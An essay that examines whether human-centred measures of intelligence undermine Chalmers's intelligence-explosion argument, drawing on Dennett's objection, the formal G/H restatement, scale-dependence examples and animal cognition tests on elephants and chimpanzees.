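# Anthropocentric measures of intelligence and whether they undermine claims about superhuman AI

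## Dennett's objection and Chalmers's two replies

A measure of intelligence is anthropocentric if its tasks, format, unit or interpretation depends on what humans are like or can do. School examinations and IQ tests are examples, as are many of the tests that compare artificial intelligence (AI) with people. Such measures raise a difficulty for the claim that AI will one day be far more intelligent than any human. That claim needs a scale that runs well past the human range, but the designers of existing scales mostly had humans in mind.

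The philosopher David Chalmers had argued that we should take seriously the possibility of an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise to far-above-human intelligence in which each generation of systems builds a more intelligent one. In 2012 another philosopher, Daniel Dennett, objected that any measure of intelligence humans devise will be too human-centred to be accurate. Chalmers replied that such a measure still captures something people care about, and that his argument may also hold on a less human-centred measure. His account of the exchange is one paragraph long.

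### From Good's machine to AI++

The argument for an intelligence explosion goes back to a 1965 article by the statistician I. J. Good, which Chalmers (2010) takes as his starting point in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would follow.

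Chalmers spells out the steps. A machine more intelligent than humans is better than humans at designing machines, so it can design a machine more intelligent than the best humans can design. If humans designed the first machine, it is no better than the best they can design, so it can design a machine more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to each successor, and if every machine does what it is capable of, the result is a sequence of ever more intelligent machines.

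Apart from the word "far", Good's definition requires little measurement. A machine that beats every human at every intellectual activity ranks higher however we weight the activities, so we don't need to combine them into a single score, but the list of activities is still a human one.

Chalmers's own version asks for more. He uses "AI" for artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then has three premises and a conclusion:

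1. AI will exist within centuries.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow within decades.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow within decades.
4. So AI++ will exist, roughly within centuries.

Each line includes the condition that there are no "defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create intelligent systems, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or active prevention.

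Chalmers argues for the first premise mainly from brain emulation. The brain is a machine, he says, and people will be able to simulate it closely enough that the simulation behaves much as a human does. The second premise relies on people building AI by a method they can extend. The third relies on a proportionality claim, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers also stipulates that intelligence is wholly a matter of behaviour, whatever goes on inside the system, and that running faster does not by itself make a system more intelligent.

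Chalmers acknowledges that his argument assumes that intelligence exists and can be compared between systems. Without that assumption, he writes, the notions of AI+ and AI++ make no sense. For simplicity, he first assumes a measure that gives every system an intelligence value, and later in the article he presents a version of the argument that doesn't need one.

The comparison with a mouse makes this assumption demanding. The argument's conclusion about AI++ presupposes a scale that can measure a mouse's intelligence, so it depends on comparing humans with non-humans even before machines are considered. A school exam would not work, because a mouse and a brick would both score zero. Comparisons of intelligence across species also have a troubled record.

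The scale must also fix the sizes of gaps, because the definition compares two distances. If *m* is the measure, and "as far beyond" means a difference in score, a machine counts as AI++ when

*m*(machine) − *m*(most intelligent human) ≥ *m*(most intelligent human) − *m*(mouse).

Suppose a test gives the mouse 1 point, the human 16 and the machine 36. The machine qualifies as AI++ because its 20-point lead over the human is larger than the human's 15-point lead over the mouse. If the same scores are reported as square roots, they become 1, 4 and 6. The order is the same, but the machine no longer qualifies, because it is only 2 points above the human while the human is 3 above the mouse. A measure that only ranks systems correctly is therefore enough for AI+, but a claim about AI++ also requires a justification for the spacing between scores.

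Nobody in the debate specified how far apart the levels of intelligence are. Awret (2012), in *Introduction*, which opens the journal symposium on Chalmers's article, says AI++ is to humans as humans are to ants, whereas Chalmers's definition uses mice. The change doesn't affect the general argument, which suggests that the definition sets the scale only loosely.

The three premises depend to different degrees on a good measure. An emulated human brain would do roughly as well as a human on any test, so an anthropocentric test can show whether emulation has made the first premise true. Such tests become a problem at the step to AI+, where the systems may differ from people in kind as well as in degree.

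### The objection

Dennett's *The Mystery of David Chalmers* (2012) is only partly about the singularity, or intelligence explosion. According to Awret, Dennett set the topic aside to discuss Chalmers's view of consciousness. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers counts Dennett as one of three mildly sceptical commentators and finds one concrete objection in his article. As Chalmers reports it, Dennett holds that any yardstick people devise for intelligence will be "so anthropocentric that it will distort what it contrives to measure".

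Taken literally, this claim covers every measure people could ever devise, so a single good one would refute it. A more cautious claim is that the measures people have, or are likely to build, distort intelligence. This claim is harder to refute and weakens forecasts about AI nearly as much, since those forecasts are based on the measures people have.

"Distort" also covers several faults. A measure may rank systems in the wrong order, which would undermine claims about both AI+ and AI++. If it gets the order right but the gaps between systems wrong, it undermines only the claims about AI++. A human-centred test can make a system seem to have an intelligence it lacks, but it can also miss abilities that no human has and no examiner thought to look for. The objection is therefore equally a reason to doubt claims of superhuman AI and confident denials of it.

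Chalmers remarks that Dennett gives no reason to deny any of the argument's premises. That is fair for the three numbered premises, but the objection has more force against the assumption, which Chalmers stated in 2010 and then set aside, that some measure assigns comparable values to humans, mice and machines. If every candidate measure distorts, the second and third premises are unclear rather than false, because nobody can say what would make them true.

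Dennett does not seem to have made the point central to his scepticism. In an onstage conversation with Chalmers in New York, which Brockman (2019) moderated and published as *Is Superintelligence Impossible?*, Dennett's doubts about superintelligence were practical. He said that building a bridge across the Atlantic is also possible, but nobody is going to do it.

Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher who also contributed to the symposium, raises a related worry in *Satori Before Singularity* (2012). He asks whether anyone can say anything intelligible about an AI+ without human values and concepts distorting the account. Films and novels usually offer a benevolent machine or a psychopathic one, and he calls both anthropocentric stereotypes that draw on the values of contemporary western society. He sketches an alternative AI+ that lacks the human conviction of being a self set apart from the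 world. Such a system might have no wish to improve itself or to produce successors. If it were the only possible kind of AI+, the explosion would never reach AI++.

Shanahan offers this to widen the discussion and makes no prediction. His worry is about motives and Dennett's is about scores, so even a perfect measure of intelligence would not resolve Shanahan's. His worry still bears on the argument, because the step from AI+ to AI++ needs systems that want to build better systems, or that somebody sets to the task. Shanahan also relies less on a scale when he defines AI+. He counts a system as AI+ only if one could not get it just by making human-level AI faster, larger or more numerous. This definition avoids a score but still uses human-level AI as the point of reference.

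### Devised by humans and centred on humans

According to Chalmers, the objection is that a measure is centred on humans because humans devise it. But humans can devise measures that are not centred on them, as the history of temperature shows.

People first judged warmth by touch, which can mislead. On a cold morning a metal railing feels colder than the wooden bench beside it, though both are the same temperature, because metal draws heat out of the hand faster. If someone takes one hand out of hot water and the other out of cold, then puts both into lukewarm water, it feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. Humans built the thermometer, and at first they had reason to trust it because its readings matched touch in the plain cases, where boiling water feels hotter than bath water and bath water feels hotter than snow. They then trusted it over touch in cases where touch gives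 inconsistent results. In the eighteenth century Daniel Fahrenheit even used the heat of the human body as one of the fixed points of his scale, and the scale works just as well for liquid nitrogen or the surface of a star.

So a measure is not human-centred just because humans devised it or because it had a human starting point. But the people who improved the thermometer could check it against something outside themselves. Two bodies left in contact come to the same reading whoever measures them, and temperature turned out to figure in physical laws that hold everywhere. Whether intelligence reflects any such quantity is an open question. If it doesn't, we have nothing to correct the human starting point against, and a version of Dennett's objection stands.

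A similar distinction applies to the achievements people cite as signs of intelligence. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) argues that admiring quantum mechanics is not an anthropocentric bias, because the theory gave surprising insight into nature and led to semiconductors and so to modern computers. The first reason is stronger, since insight into nature would count for any inquirer, while the usefulness of semiconductors counts only for beings who want computers. So although humans picked the example, part of the reason for picking it does not depend on what humans are like.

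### Where humans enter a measure

A measure of intelligence can be anthropocentric in its choice of tasks, the format of the test, the unit or ceiling of the scale, or the inference from a score to an ability. A school mathematics exam is anthropocentric in all four ways. Calling a measure anthropocentric is therefore not very informative without specifying which of these apply. This division is a working tool for comparing measures, and neither Dennett nor Chalmers makes it.

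The examiners choose tasks that schools teach and that separate one pupil from another. They leave out tasks every pupil can do, such as telling a cup from the jug behind it, and tasks no pupil can do, such as factoring a 200-digit number in the head. The exam therefore covers only tasks on which humans differ from one another, and a non-human system's strengths or weaknesses may lie almost entirely outside that range.

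The questions are in written language, on paper, and must be answered within three hours. A candidate who cannot read that language will fail even if they know the mathematics.

The marks run from 0 to 100. If the best pupil gets 100, a mathematician a thousand times better also gets 100, so the marks don't measure the difference between them. Grading on a curve makes the unit depend even more on humans, because a grade is then a position among the pupils who happened to sit the exam.

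Chalmers briefly uses a human unit, IQ points, in his 2012 reply. The economist Robin Hanson had pointed to the Flynn effect, a rise in IQ scores of about three points a decade, as another route to AI++. Chalmers answers that three centuries of this would add perhaps 90 points, which would reach AI+ at best and fall well short of the gap between human and mouse. He is very likely right, but mice have no IQ scores, so the comparison relies on an intuitive scale of intelligence rather than on IQ points.

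The inference from score to ability is the easiest of the four places to overlook. A university admits the pupil with 95 marks because people who scored 95 in the past have usually managed to learn engineering. That evidence comes only from humans. A program that stores old exam papers and their answers might also score 95 and be unable to learn anything, even if the examiners marked its paper correctly.

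The remedy depends on which of the four is at fault. Testers can change a format or add harder questions. A human unit may need no remedy, just as Fahrenheit's needed none. An inference that rests on human track records needs new evidence about the systems in question, which harder questions will not provide.

### What the two replies need

In his first reply, Chalmers accepts for the sake of argument that the measure is anthropocentric. He writes that such a measure will "at least capture something that we humans care about", so if the argument is sound, its conclusion is still enormously significant.

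The first reply succeeds only if the measure still captures what people care about when the score is above the human range and the system is not human. It is not enough that examination marks correlate with useful abilities among pupils. The reply also depends on the condition "if the argument is sound", and the argument must be sound for the same measure throughout. Suppose a test measures skill at conversation. People care about conversation, and a machine far better at it than any human would be remarkable. But being better at conversation does not make a system better at building machines that converse, so the third premise has no support on that measure, however important conversation is. The first reply therefore needs a measure on which higher scores go with both something people value and a greater ability to build systems that score higher.

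The second reply is that the argument "may still go through" on a less anthropocentric measure, one that humans do not devise. Since humans devise any measure they use, this is best read as a measure whose content does not depend on humans. The reply works only if such a measure exists and gives humans, mice and machines values far enough apart and well enough spaced for talk of AI++ to be meaningful. In the 2019 conversation Chalmers offered a working definition closer to such a measure, on which intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals across a very wide range of goals. The definition mentions no human task, but someone still has to decide which goals belong to the range and how much each one counts.

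The premises then need new support. Chalmers shows how he would provide it when he answers commentators who think that intelligence involves more than information-processing. He says one can equate intelligence with understanding and run the argument again: emulation would give AI with human understanding, extension would take it further, and systems with greater understanding could create systems with greater understanding still. Each step is a claim about understanding in particular, and someone could accept the first two and doubt the last. Any other measure would need the same kind of support, which Chalmers doesn't give in his second reply, where he writes only "may".

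The measure also can't be too far removed from humans. Another contributor, Selmer Bringsjord, had argued that ordinary computers can never reach AI++ because they can never create machines of a higher computational class. Chalmers objects that this treats intelligence as computational class, which is too remote from the ordinary notion to bear on arguments that use anything like it. He points out that a single computational class already includes the whole range from mice through apes and ordinary people to Einstein. The same standard applies to his own second reply. A measure that leaves humans out must still rank Einstein above a mouse, and must stay close enough to what people mean by intelligence for a very high score to matter to them.

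## The explosion argument restated without the word intelligence

In his 2012 reply, Chalmers wrote only that the argument "may" go through on a less anthropocentric measure, but he had already shown how in a section of his 2010 article called "The Intelligence Explosion Without Intelligence". The section is for readers who doubt that intelligence is one thing, or that a notion fitted to humans carries over to machines. It replaces intelligence with cognitive capacities, which are specific abilities, such as programming or planning, on which one can compare systems.

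The restated argument uses two capacities, *G* and *H*, in place of intelligence, which filled both roles in the original. *G* is self-amplifying, meaning that a system with more of it is better, by at least the same proportion, at building systems that have it. *H* is a capacity people care about, such as doing science, and it must rise when *G* has risen far enough. If people can build a system with more *G* than they have themselves, then both *G* and *H* will explode unless a defeater intervenes. Chalmers suggests programming ability as a candidate for *G* and some specific reasoning ability for *H*.

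The restated version also drops the comparison with a mouse. It ends with systems whose *G* and *H* far exceed human levels, and Chalmers illustrates "far" with a hundredfold increase, so the argument doesn't require measuring an animal's programming ability.

### Tracking and self-amplification

Chalmers defines a parameter as a function that assigns a positive number to every cognitive system. A parameter measures a capacity if one system gets a higher number than another exactly when it has more of that capacity. The numbers therefore only have to rank systems by capacity. Chalmers mentions that one might also want the sizes of the numbers to match degrees of the capacity, but he doesn't require it, even though his next definition relies on those sizes.

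*G* strictly tracks *H* within a class of systems if, whenever a and b belong to the class and *G*(a) > *G*(b),

*H*(a) / *H*(b) ≥ *G*(a) / *G*(b).

If *G* strictly tracks *H*, a system with twice the *G* has at least twice the *H*. Loose tracking requires only that, for any level of *H*, there is some level of *G* above which every system in the class exceeds that level of *H*. Suppose *H* rises by one point each time *G* rises tenfold. *G* does not strictly track *H*, because raising *G* from 10 to 100 might raise *H* only from 1 to 2. But *G* loosely tracks *H*, because *H* will exceed any given level once *G* is large enough.

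Two capacities can rise together without one tracking the other even loosely. If *H* = 2 − 1/*G*, every increase in *G* increases *H*, but *H* never reaches 2, however large *G* becomes.

Chalmers then defines *G*′, the capacity to create systems with *G*. For any system x, *G*′(x) is the highest *G* of any system x can create. If a programmer scores 10 at programming and the best program she could write would score 11, her *G* is 10 and her *G*′ is 11.

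*G* is self-amplifying, relative to some starting system, if that system can build something with more *G* than it has, and if *G* strictly tracks *G*′ among the systems downstream from it (its creations, their creations and so on, with *G* rising at every step). The second condition is the proportionality claim behind the step from AI+ to AI++, applied to a particular capacity instead of intelligence.

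### Deriving the explosion

Assume that *G* is self-amplifying relative to people and that it loosely tracks *H*. The conclusion follows in five steps.

1. People can build a system with more *G* than they have. Call people AI₀ and the new system AI₁, and let δ be the ratio *G*(AI₁)/*G*(AI₀), which is greater than 1.
2. AI₁ has δ times as much *G* as people do. By strict tracking it also has at least δ times their *G*′, so the best system it can build scores at least δ times as high as the best system people can build.
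3. The best system people can build is at least as good as AI₁, since they built AI₁. So AI₁ can build a system, AI₂, with at least δ times its own *G*.
4. The same reasoning applies to AI₂ and to each successor. After n generations, *G* is at least δⁿ times the human level.
5. Because δ is greater than 1, δⁿ eventually passes any number. By loose tracking, *H* eventually passes any level too.

The steps establish only what each system can do. Chalmers adds that systems will do it "absent defeaters".

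If *G* grows by 10% a generation, it takes 49 generations to rise a hundredfold; at 50%, it takes 12. If *H* lags, so that a hundredfold rise in *H* needs a thousandfold rise in *G*, the figures become 73 and 18. As Chalmers points out, proportionality therefore only has to hold for a few dozen generations, not forever.

The result is very different if the gains shrink. Suppose they start at 10% and halve with each generation. After three generations *G* is 1.18 times its starting value, and it eventually levels off near 1.21 times. If the gains shrink more slowly, as 10% divided by the number of the generation (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on), *G* has no ceiling. But a hundredfold rise then takes about 6 × 10¹⁹ generations, so growth without limit can still be far too slow to count as an explosion.

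The derivation counts generations but does not specify how long each one lasts. At one year each, 49 generations take about half a century, roughly the longest period that Chalmers's "within decades" could cover. At one month each, they take about four years. Chalmers gets his timescale from a separate assumption, that later systems will run on much faster hardware than the human brain. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of AI systems that help to build their successors, treats the length of a generation as a variable. If generations have a minimum length, growth can still be faster than exponential, but it cannot approach infinity by a fixed date. Chalmers's conclusion does not require infinite growth, so this limit does not refute it.

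### A change of scale can change the verdict

Chalmers admits that the soundness of the argument depends on the measure. If it succeeds on one measure of intelligence, he writes, there will almost certainly be a rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails. The same point applies equally to *G*.

A series of systems, each with twice the *G* of its creator, can also be measured on a second scale that gives the base-2 logarithm of *G*.

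| Generation | *G* | Gain in *G* | Logarithm of *G* | Gain in the logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | | 1 | |
| 2 | 4 | 100% | 2 | 100% |
| 3 | 8 | 100% | 3 | 50% |
| 4 | 16 | 100% | 4 | 33% |
| 5 | 32 | 100% | 5 | 25% |

On the first scale, each generation scores twice as high as the last, and *G* is self-amplifying. On the logarithmic scale, the percentage gains shrink and strict tracking fails. The second system scores twice as high as the first (2 against 1), but the best system it can build scores only one and a half times as high as the best the first can build (3 against 2).

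The fifth system writes the same programs whichever column we use to describe it, but the relative sizes of the steps depend on the scale. The step from 16 to 32 is eight times as large as the step from 2 to 4 on the first scale, and the same size on the second. Proportionality is a claim about the sizes of steps, so it can be true on one scale and false on the other.

Rescaling can also turn a stall into an explosion. In the series that levels off near 1.21, the distance to the limit shrinks by about half with each generation. If the score is instead 1 divided by that distance, the scores are 4.7, 8.8, 17 and 34, roughly doubling each time.

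The choice of scale has already caused confusion in arguments about AI. Princeton CITP, the blog of a university centre for technology policy, uses computer chess to argue against the explosion, because chess ratings rose almost linearly for more than thirty years while computing power grew exponentially. The ratings are on the Elo scale, on which a player 100 points ahead should win 64% of the time. Those are odds of about 1.8 to 1, and every further 100 points multiplies the odds by 1.8 again. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength, on which the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds of winning. On that measure, progress over the same period was exponential.

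In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, which similarly found that performance rose linearly as computing power grew exponentially. The point about Elo weakens the evidence from chess and Go, but not from the other three tasks, which have no opponent and so can't be rescored as odds of winning. Thorstad invites defenders of the explosion argument to produce a measure that does show exponential gains. Given the logarithm example, they would also have to explain why that measure is the right one. METR's time horizon, which rates AI systems by how long people take to do the same tasks, needs the same justification.

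Chalmers's remedy is to admit only measures that agree well enough with intuitive judgements of intelligence. He also suggests defining AI++ as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, say 100 times, provided that 100 times on the chosen scale could reasonably be called superintelligence. In both cases, human judgement determines how far apart levels of intelligence are on the scale. This is a real concession to Dennett, because people learned to judge the size of differences in ability by comparing themselves with one another and with a few animals. Chalmers has to apply the same judgement to machines far outside both groups.

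The choice of scale matters much more for whether *G* amplifies itself than for whether *H* eventually follows. If *H* can rise without limit, so can its logarithm, and *G* still loosely tracks it.

### One measure for the growth and another for the stakes

Once *G* and *H* are separated, each of Chalmers's two replies to Dennett suits a different one. The reply about what people care about suits *H*, which has to matter to people and may be best measured by a human-centred test. The reply about a less anthropocentric measure suits *G*, which need not interest anyone for its own sake and could be a technical ability that no human examiner would think to test.

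So Dennett's objection has little force against *H*, and for *G* one can look for a measure less tied to human tests. But these replies concern different measures, so together they establish an important conclusion only if *G* tracks *H*. Otherwise, an ability nobody cares about might explode without any improvement in the abilities people do care about.

Evidence from humans is a weak basis for the premise. Among people, skill at science could rise exactly in step with skill at programming, up to the best human, who scores 10 at both. Above that level, skill at science could rise slowly to 12 and stop, even as skill at programming kept rising. A survey of every person alive would find a perfect correlation, but it would find the same correlation if the two skills rose together indefinitely. The argument works only in the second case, and we could not determine from the survey which case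 is true.

There is also a reason to expect machines' abilities to be less closely correlated than people's. People have the same general kind of brain, and many have had similar schooling, which may be why someone good at one mental task tends to be good at others. A machine built to program need not have a similar brain or schooling. Chalmers acknowledges that correlations found within humans may not carry over to artificial systems, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI to have an unfamiliar mix of abilities, superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others. How far the abilities of actual AI systems rise together is an empirical question, and some of the evidence comes from giving AI human ability tests.

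Some people who warn about superintelligence accept part of this. If Anyone Builds It's *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?* answers no, and grants that greater intelligence may not always translate directly into greater power. One can therefore reject a single scale and still expect machines to surpass humans by a wide margin, but one can't assume that growth in one ability brings growth in all the others.

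Chalmers weakens the tracking requirement by noting that *G* and *H* need not be correlated across all possible systems. It is enough that they rise together within some type of system, perhaps a particular family of designs, that can build better systems of the same type. This makes the premise easier to satisfy, but someone then has to find that family and stay within it, and the designs that improve fastest may lie outside it.

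Chalmers also allows *G* to track *H*′, the capacity to create systems with *H*, instead of *H* itself. A designer can lack an ability and still build it into something else, as programmers did when they wrote chess programs that beat them. His own example is happiness. It is not very plausible that better designers are happier, but somewhat more plausible that they are better at creating happy systems. Happiness could then explode along with design ability, either in the main line of systems or in offshoots.

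The drawback of this second change is that *H* no longer comes automatically, since the designers have to choose to produce it. A sequence of systems might become able to create enormous happiness or cure every disease without ever doing either.

### Three kinds of obstacle

On Chalmers's analysis, an explosion needs self-amplification, correlation and manifestation (systems using the capacities they have). He names an obstacle to each. Correlation fails when a capacity amplifies itself but brings little that people care about. Chalmers regards the extent of correlation as an open question, though he suspects there will be enough to make any explosion interesting.

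Structural obstacles are possible reasons why no self-amplifying capacity of the relevant kind exists. Humans may already be near the upper limit of what is possible. Much greater capacities may be possible, but humans may be unable to build anything better than themselves. Or they may be able to, but with diminishing returns after that. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop close to the limit. He takes his earlier arguments for AI and AI+ as some reason to think that people can get started with capacities such as programming. He considers diminishing returns the most serious of the three obstacles.

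Drew McDermott, an AI researcher in the 2012 symposium, pressed this last point by observing that a series of exponentially shrinking increases reaches a limit, as the one ending near 1.21 does. Chalmers answers that his argument stipulates a minimum gain at every step, so the conclusion follows. This is correct, but it leaves open whether each step will actually produce that gain. Chalmers agrees that this is the key issue, and was mildly disappointed that no commentator in the symposium concentrated on it.

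In support of his argument, Chalmers suggests that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average human is relatively small, yet it was the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the very start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. To show that later research gets harder, he cites the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research, which fell from more than forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Thorstad also objects that Chalmers switches between intelligence and design ability, even though many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and worse at designing computers.

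The restated argument avoids the slide by letting *G* be design ability. Thorstad considers this move and raises a more damaging objection, that it is not obvious the machines Turing designed had any design ability. If they had none, the example cannot show that better designers build proportionately better designers. That leaves proportionality with very little support in the 2010 article. But Thorstad's drug figures don't refute it, because they come from human researchers whose abilities were not growing from one discovery to the next.

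A teacher in an audience at Berkeley gave Chalmers a test of the reasoning. A superteacher is someone taught to surpass every existing teacher. Training teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. The argument has the same form as Good's, but few people would accept its conclusion. Chalmers doubts that ordinary methods could produce a superteacher, or that a teacher who is 10% better produces pupils who are 10% better at teaching. The capacity of the human brain would also bring diminishing returns. A defender can say that AI design differs because designers can change the machine itself as well as how it is trained. That may be right, but the support for it has to come from facts about machine design rather than from the form of the argument.

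Manifestation obstacles are the defeaters from the original argument. Chalmers divides them into situational obstacles, such as a shortage of resources, and motivational obstacles, such as a lack of interest. He thinks motivational obstacles are the most likely to stop an explosion, and better measurement would not remove them.

Chalmers notes that the line between structural and situational obstacles is not sharp. If a system knows how to design a better successor but lacks the energy to run it, we can say either that it has the capacity but cannot use it or that it lacks the capacity. If the shortage counts as a defeater, it is an exception Chalmers has already allowed for, whereas if it limits *G*′, it makes a premise false. Treating more obstacles as defeaters makes the argument harder to refute but less informative about what will happen.

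### The complaint that G is unspecified

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present these ideas in New York in 2009, before the article appeared. He asked how anyone could tell AI from AI+ without a way to measure intelligence, and Chalmers answered that the argument depended only on a quantity *G*. Pigliucci objected on his blog, Rationally Speaking (2009), that Chalmers had not specified *G*, the cognitive capacities he associated with it, or the mathematical function that was supposed to connect them.

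The published article deals with part of this. It offers candidates for *G* and *H*, and its definitions of strict and loose tracking specify how capacities must be connected. It still doesn't identify which capacity *G* is, but it doesn't have to, because the argument applies to any capacity that meets the two conditions for self-amplification. Scientists also work with things they know only by their role. In the 1860s, Gregor Mendel explained the traits of pea plants by hereditary factors without knowing what the factors were made of.

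Mendel, however, could test his hypothesis by counting peas. Testing a candidate for *G* would mean choosing a capacity, measuring it in a series of systems, and checking whether systems with more of it can build proportionately better successors. Researchers attempt roughly this when they measure the ability of AI systems to improve AI. Until a candidate passes, the article shows that an explosion would follow from certain conditions but gives little reason to think that anything meets them. Pigliucci's complaint therefore succeeds against the argument as a forecast, though not against its logic.

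Specifying *G* also brings back the problem of measurement. Suppose we choose programming ability and measure it with a test written by human programmers, marked out of 100, on which the best human scores 20. No machine can then score more than five times as high as that human, so a hundredfold rise is impossible on this test, however good the machines become at programming or at building their successors.

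## Tests that misjudged animals

Comparative psychologists have given other animals human-devised tests for more than a century. If human-centred tests distort the measurement of intelligence, as Dennett claims, these psychologists' results should show the distortion. Later experiments on the same species can also show whether people could find and correct it.

### Elephants and the small mirror

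In the mirror test, an experimenter marks an animal's body in a place the animal can see only in a mirror. If the animal looks in the mirror and then touches the mark on its own body, the experimenter concludes that it recognises itself, which many researchers treat as a sign of self-awareness. Two Asian elephants failed an early version of the test, in which the mirror was fairly small and stood well beyond the reach of their trunks.

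Plotnik, de Waal and Reiss (2006), in *Self-recognition in an Asian elephant*, suspected the set-up was to blame. They built an elephant-proof mirror almost 2.5 metres square at the Bronx Zoo, where three adult females, Happy, Maxine and Patty, could touch it and try to look behind it. All three began using it to inspect themselves. Maxine, for example, stood at the mirror and used her trunk to pull her ear slowly forward.

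A keeper then painted a visible X on one side of each elephant's head and an invisible X on the other, to check whether the elephants were responding to the paint's smell or feel. On the first day, Happy touched her head 12 times while she was at the mirror or within 90 seconds of leaving it, always on or near the visible mark. Maxine and Patty touched neither mark, and Happy did not pass again on later days.

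One elephant passing on one day is weak evidence. Plotnik and colleagues respond that in some studies fewer than half of chimpanzees pass, and that apes who do pass lose interest in the mark within minutes. They also suggest that a small paint mark may be trivial to an elephant. Primates groom particular spots on their bodies, whereas elephants throw dust and mud over themselves. If so, the larger mirror corrected the test's format, but the task still favours animals that care about a spot on the face.

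Researchers have since changed the task. Dolphins have no hands or trunk to touch a mark with, so Loth, Güntürkün and colleagues (2022), in *Through the looking glass*, put visible dye around one eye and transparent dye around the other. Dale and Plotnik (2017), in *Elephants know when their bodies are obstacles to success*, replaced the mirror test with one adapted from a test for children. An elephant stood on a mat, picked up a stick tied to the mat, and had to pass the stick to an experimenter, which it could do only after stepping off. The elephants stepped off significantly more often than in control trials where they didn't need to. But knowing that one's body is in the way differs from recognising one's reflection, so passing this test doesn't show that an elephant would pass the mirror test.

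The elephants' early failure also counts against Chalmers's first reply, that even an anthropocentric measure captures something people care about. People care about the mirror test because they infer self-awareness from it, and Ahmad, Reiderman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Wild recognition* that self-awareness has implications for the ethical standing of animals. But if Plotnik and colleagues are right about the small mirror, the early result depended partly on whether the elephants could reach the glass, which isn't something people care about. So even a test designed to detect something important may not capture what people care about.

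### A stick is the wrong tool for a trunk

In the early twentieth century, the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler found that chimpanzees could use sticks and boxes to get bananas hung out of reach. Elephants did badly on similar problems, which was surprising in an animal with a large brain and a complex social life. *Insightful Problem Solving in an Asian Elephant* (Foerder, Galloway and colleagues, 2011) reports another test, with three elephants at the National Zoo in Washington. The researchers gave them bamboo sticks and placed fruit out of reach beyond the bars. The elephants scratched themselves with the sticks and pried at the doors, but never used them to reach for the fruit.

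The experimenters then hung fruit from a cable outdoors and provided something to stand on. Kandula, a seven-year-old male, had a plastic cube, and the two females had an aluminium tub. For six sessions Kandula did not use the cube to get food. In the seventh he rolled it under the fruit, put his front feet on it and reached up. The next day he used it nine times to reach food and other objects. When the experimenters hid the cube he found it, and when they replaced it with a tractor tyre he used the tyre in three sessions out of four.

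Foerder and colleagues blame elephants' earlier failures on testers who treated the trunk like a primate's hand. An elephant also uses its trunk to smell and feel for food. Holding a stick curls the tip backwards and may close it, so the elephant loses track of the food. Standing on a cube leaves the trunk free to smell and feel for it.

This explanation fits Kandula better than the females. In 28 sessions, neither female moved the tub to the food, although it would have left their trunks free and keepers had already trained both to push large objects. Changing the tool changed the result for only one of the three elephants. Foerder and colleagues call Kandula's solution insight because it came suddenly and without trial and error, but they acknowledge that the term is controversial. An animal might also switch strategy abruptly once it has gathered enough evidence. Either way, Kandula could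 use an object as a tool to get food, an ability the test with sticks had not revealed.

It is less clear whether the cube was a new test or a new way of giving the same one. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *On the universality of cognitive tests*, distinguish the task, which must be identical for every subject, from the interface, which testers adapt to each one. A fair interface neither adds information about the task nor hides any. For example, giving a deaf person a written test and a blind person a spoken one changes only the interface, and so does giving an elephant a larger mirror. But moving a platform into place is arguably a different problem from pulling food in with a stick. If so, Kandula's success is evidence of what elephants can do, but not of how they compare with a chimpanzee that uses a stick.

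### The chimpanzee who beat the students

A badly matched test can also make an animal look more able than it is. Inoue and Matsuzawa reported in *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (2007) that a young chimpanzee, Ayumu, remembered numerals better than university students. Five numerals, such as 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9, appeared at scattered positions on a touchscreen, and white squares then covered them. The subject had to touch the squares in numerical order. Someone touching them at random would succeed once in 120 attempts.

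Ayumu and the students both got about 80% right when they had 650 milliseconds to look, according to Society for Science's *Primate memory showdown*. With only 210 milliseconds, too little time to scan the screen by moving their eyes, the students fell to about 40% while Ayumu stayed near 80%. Ayumu's mother, Ai, did worse than the average student. Inoue and Matsuzawa compared Ayumu's performance to eidetic imagery, the ability to retain a detailed image of a scene after a brief look.

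All the subjects used the same apparatus and procedure, but they had different amounts of practice. Ayumu had started learning the order of the numerals at four and a version of the memory task at about five. In the comparison, each chimpanzee had ten sessions of 50 trials and each student had one. Silberberg and Kearns (2009), in *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, gave practice on the task to two people, who then matched Ayumu's accuracy. Two people are enough to counter the claim that adult humans lack the capacity.

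Ayumu did score 80%, but that didn't show a memory beyond the human range. The correction also took time to spread. In *Humans 1, Chimps 0*, Collins admits that he wrote a post called "Chimps 1, Humans 0" in 2012, three years after Silberberg and Kearns published their result.

It is also hard to say what equal practice would be, because the students had used numerals since childhood, while Ayumu met them only in the laboratory. The comparison also depends on the memory task. In *On the working memory of humans and great apes*, Read, Manrique and Walker (2021) review the evidence on working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, and conclude that chimpanzees can hold about two items and humans about seven. But in an experiment where chimpanzees had to avoid boxes they had already chosen, the best performers remembered at least four items, and one young chimpanzee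 more than seven, according to The Conversation's *Chimpanzees' working memory is remarkably similar to our own*.

### A standard that humans do not meet

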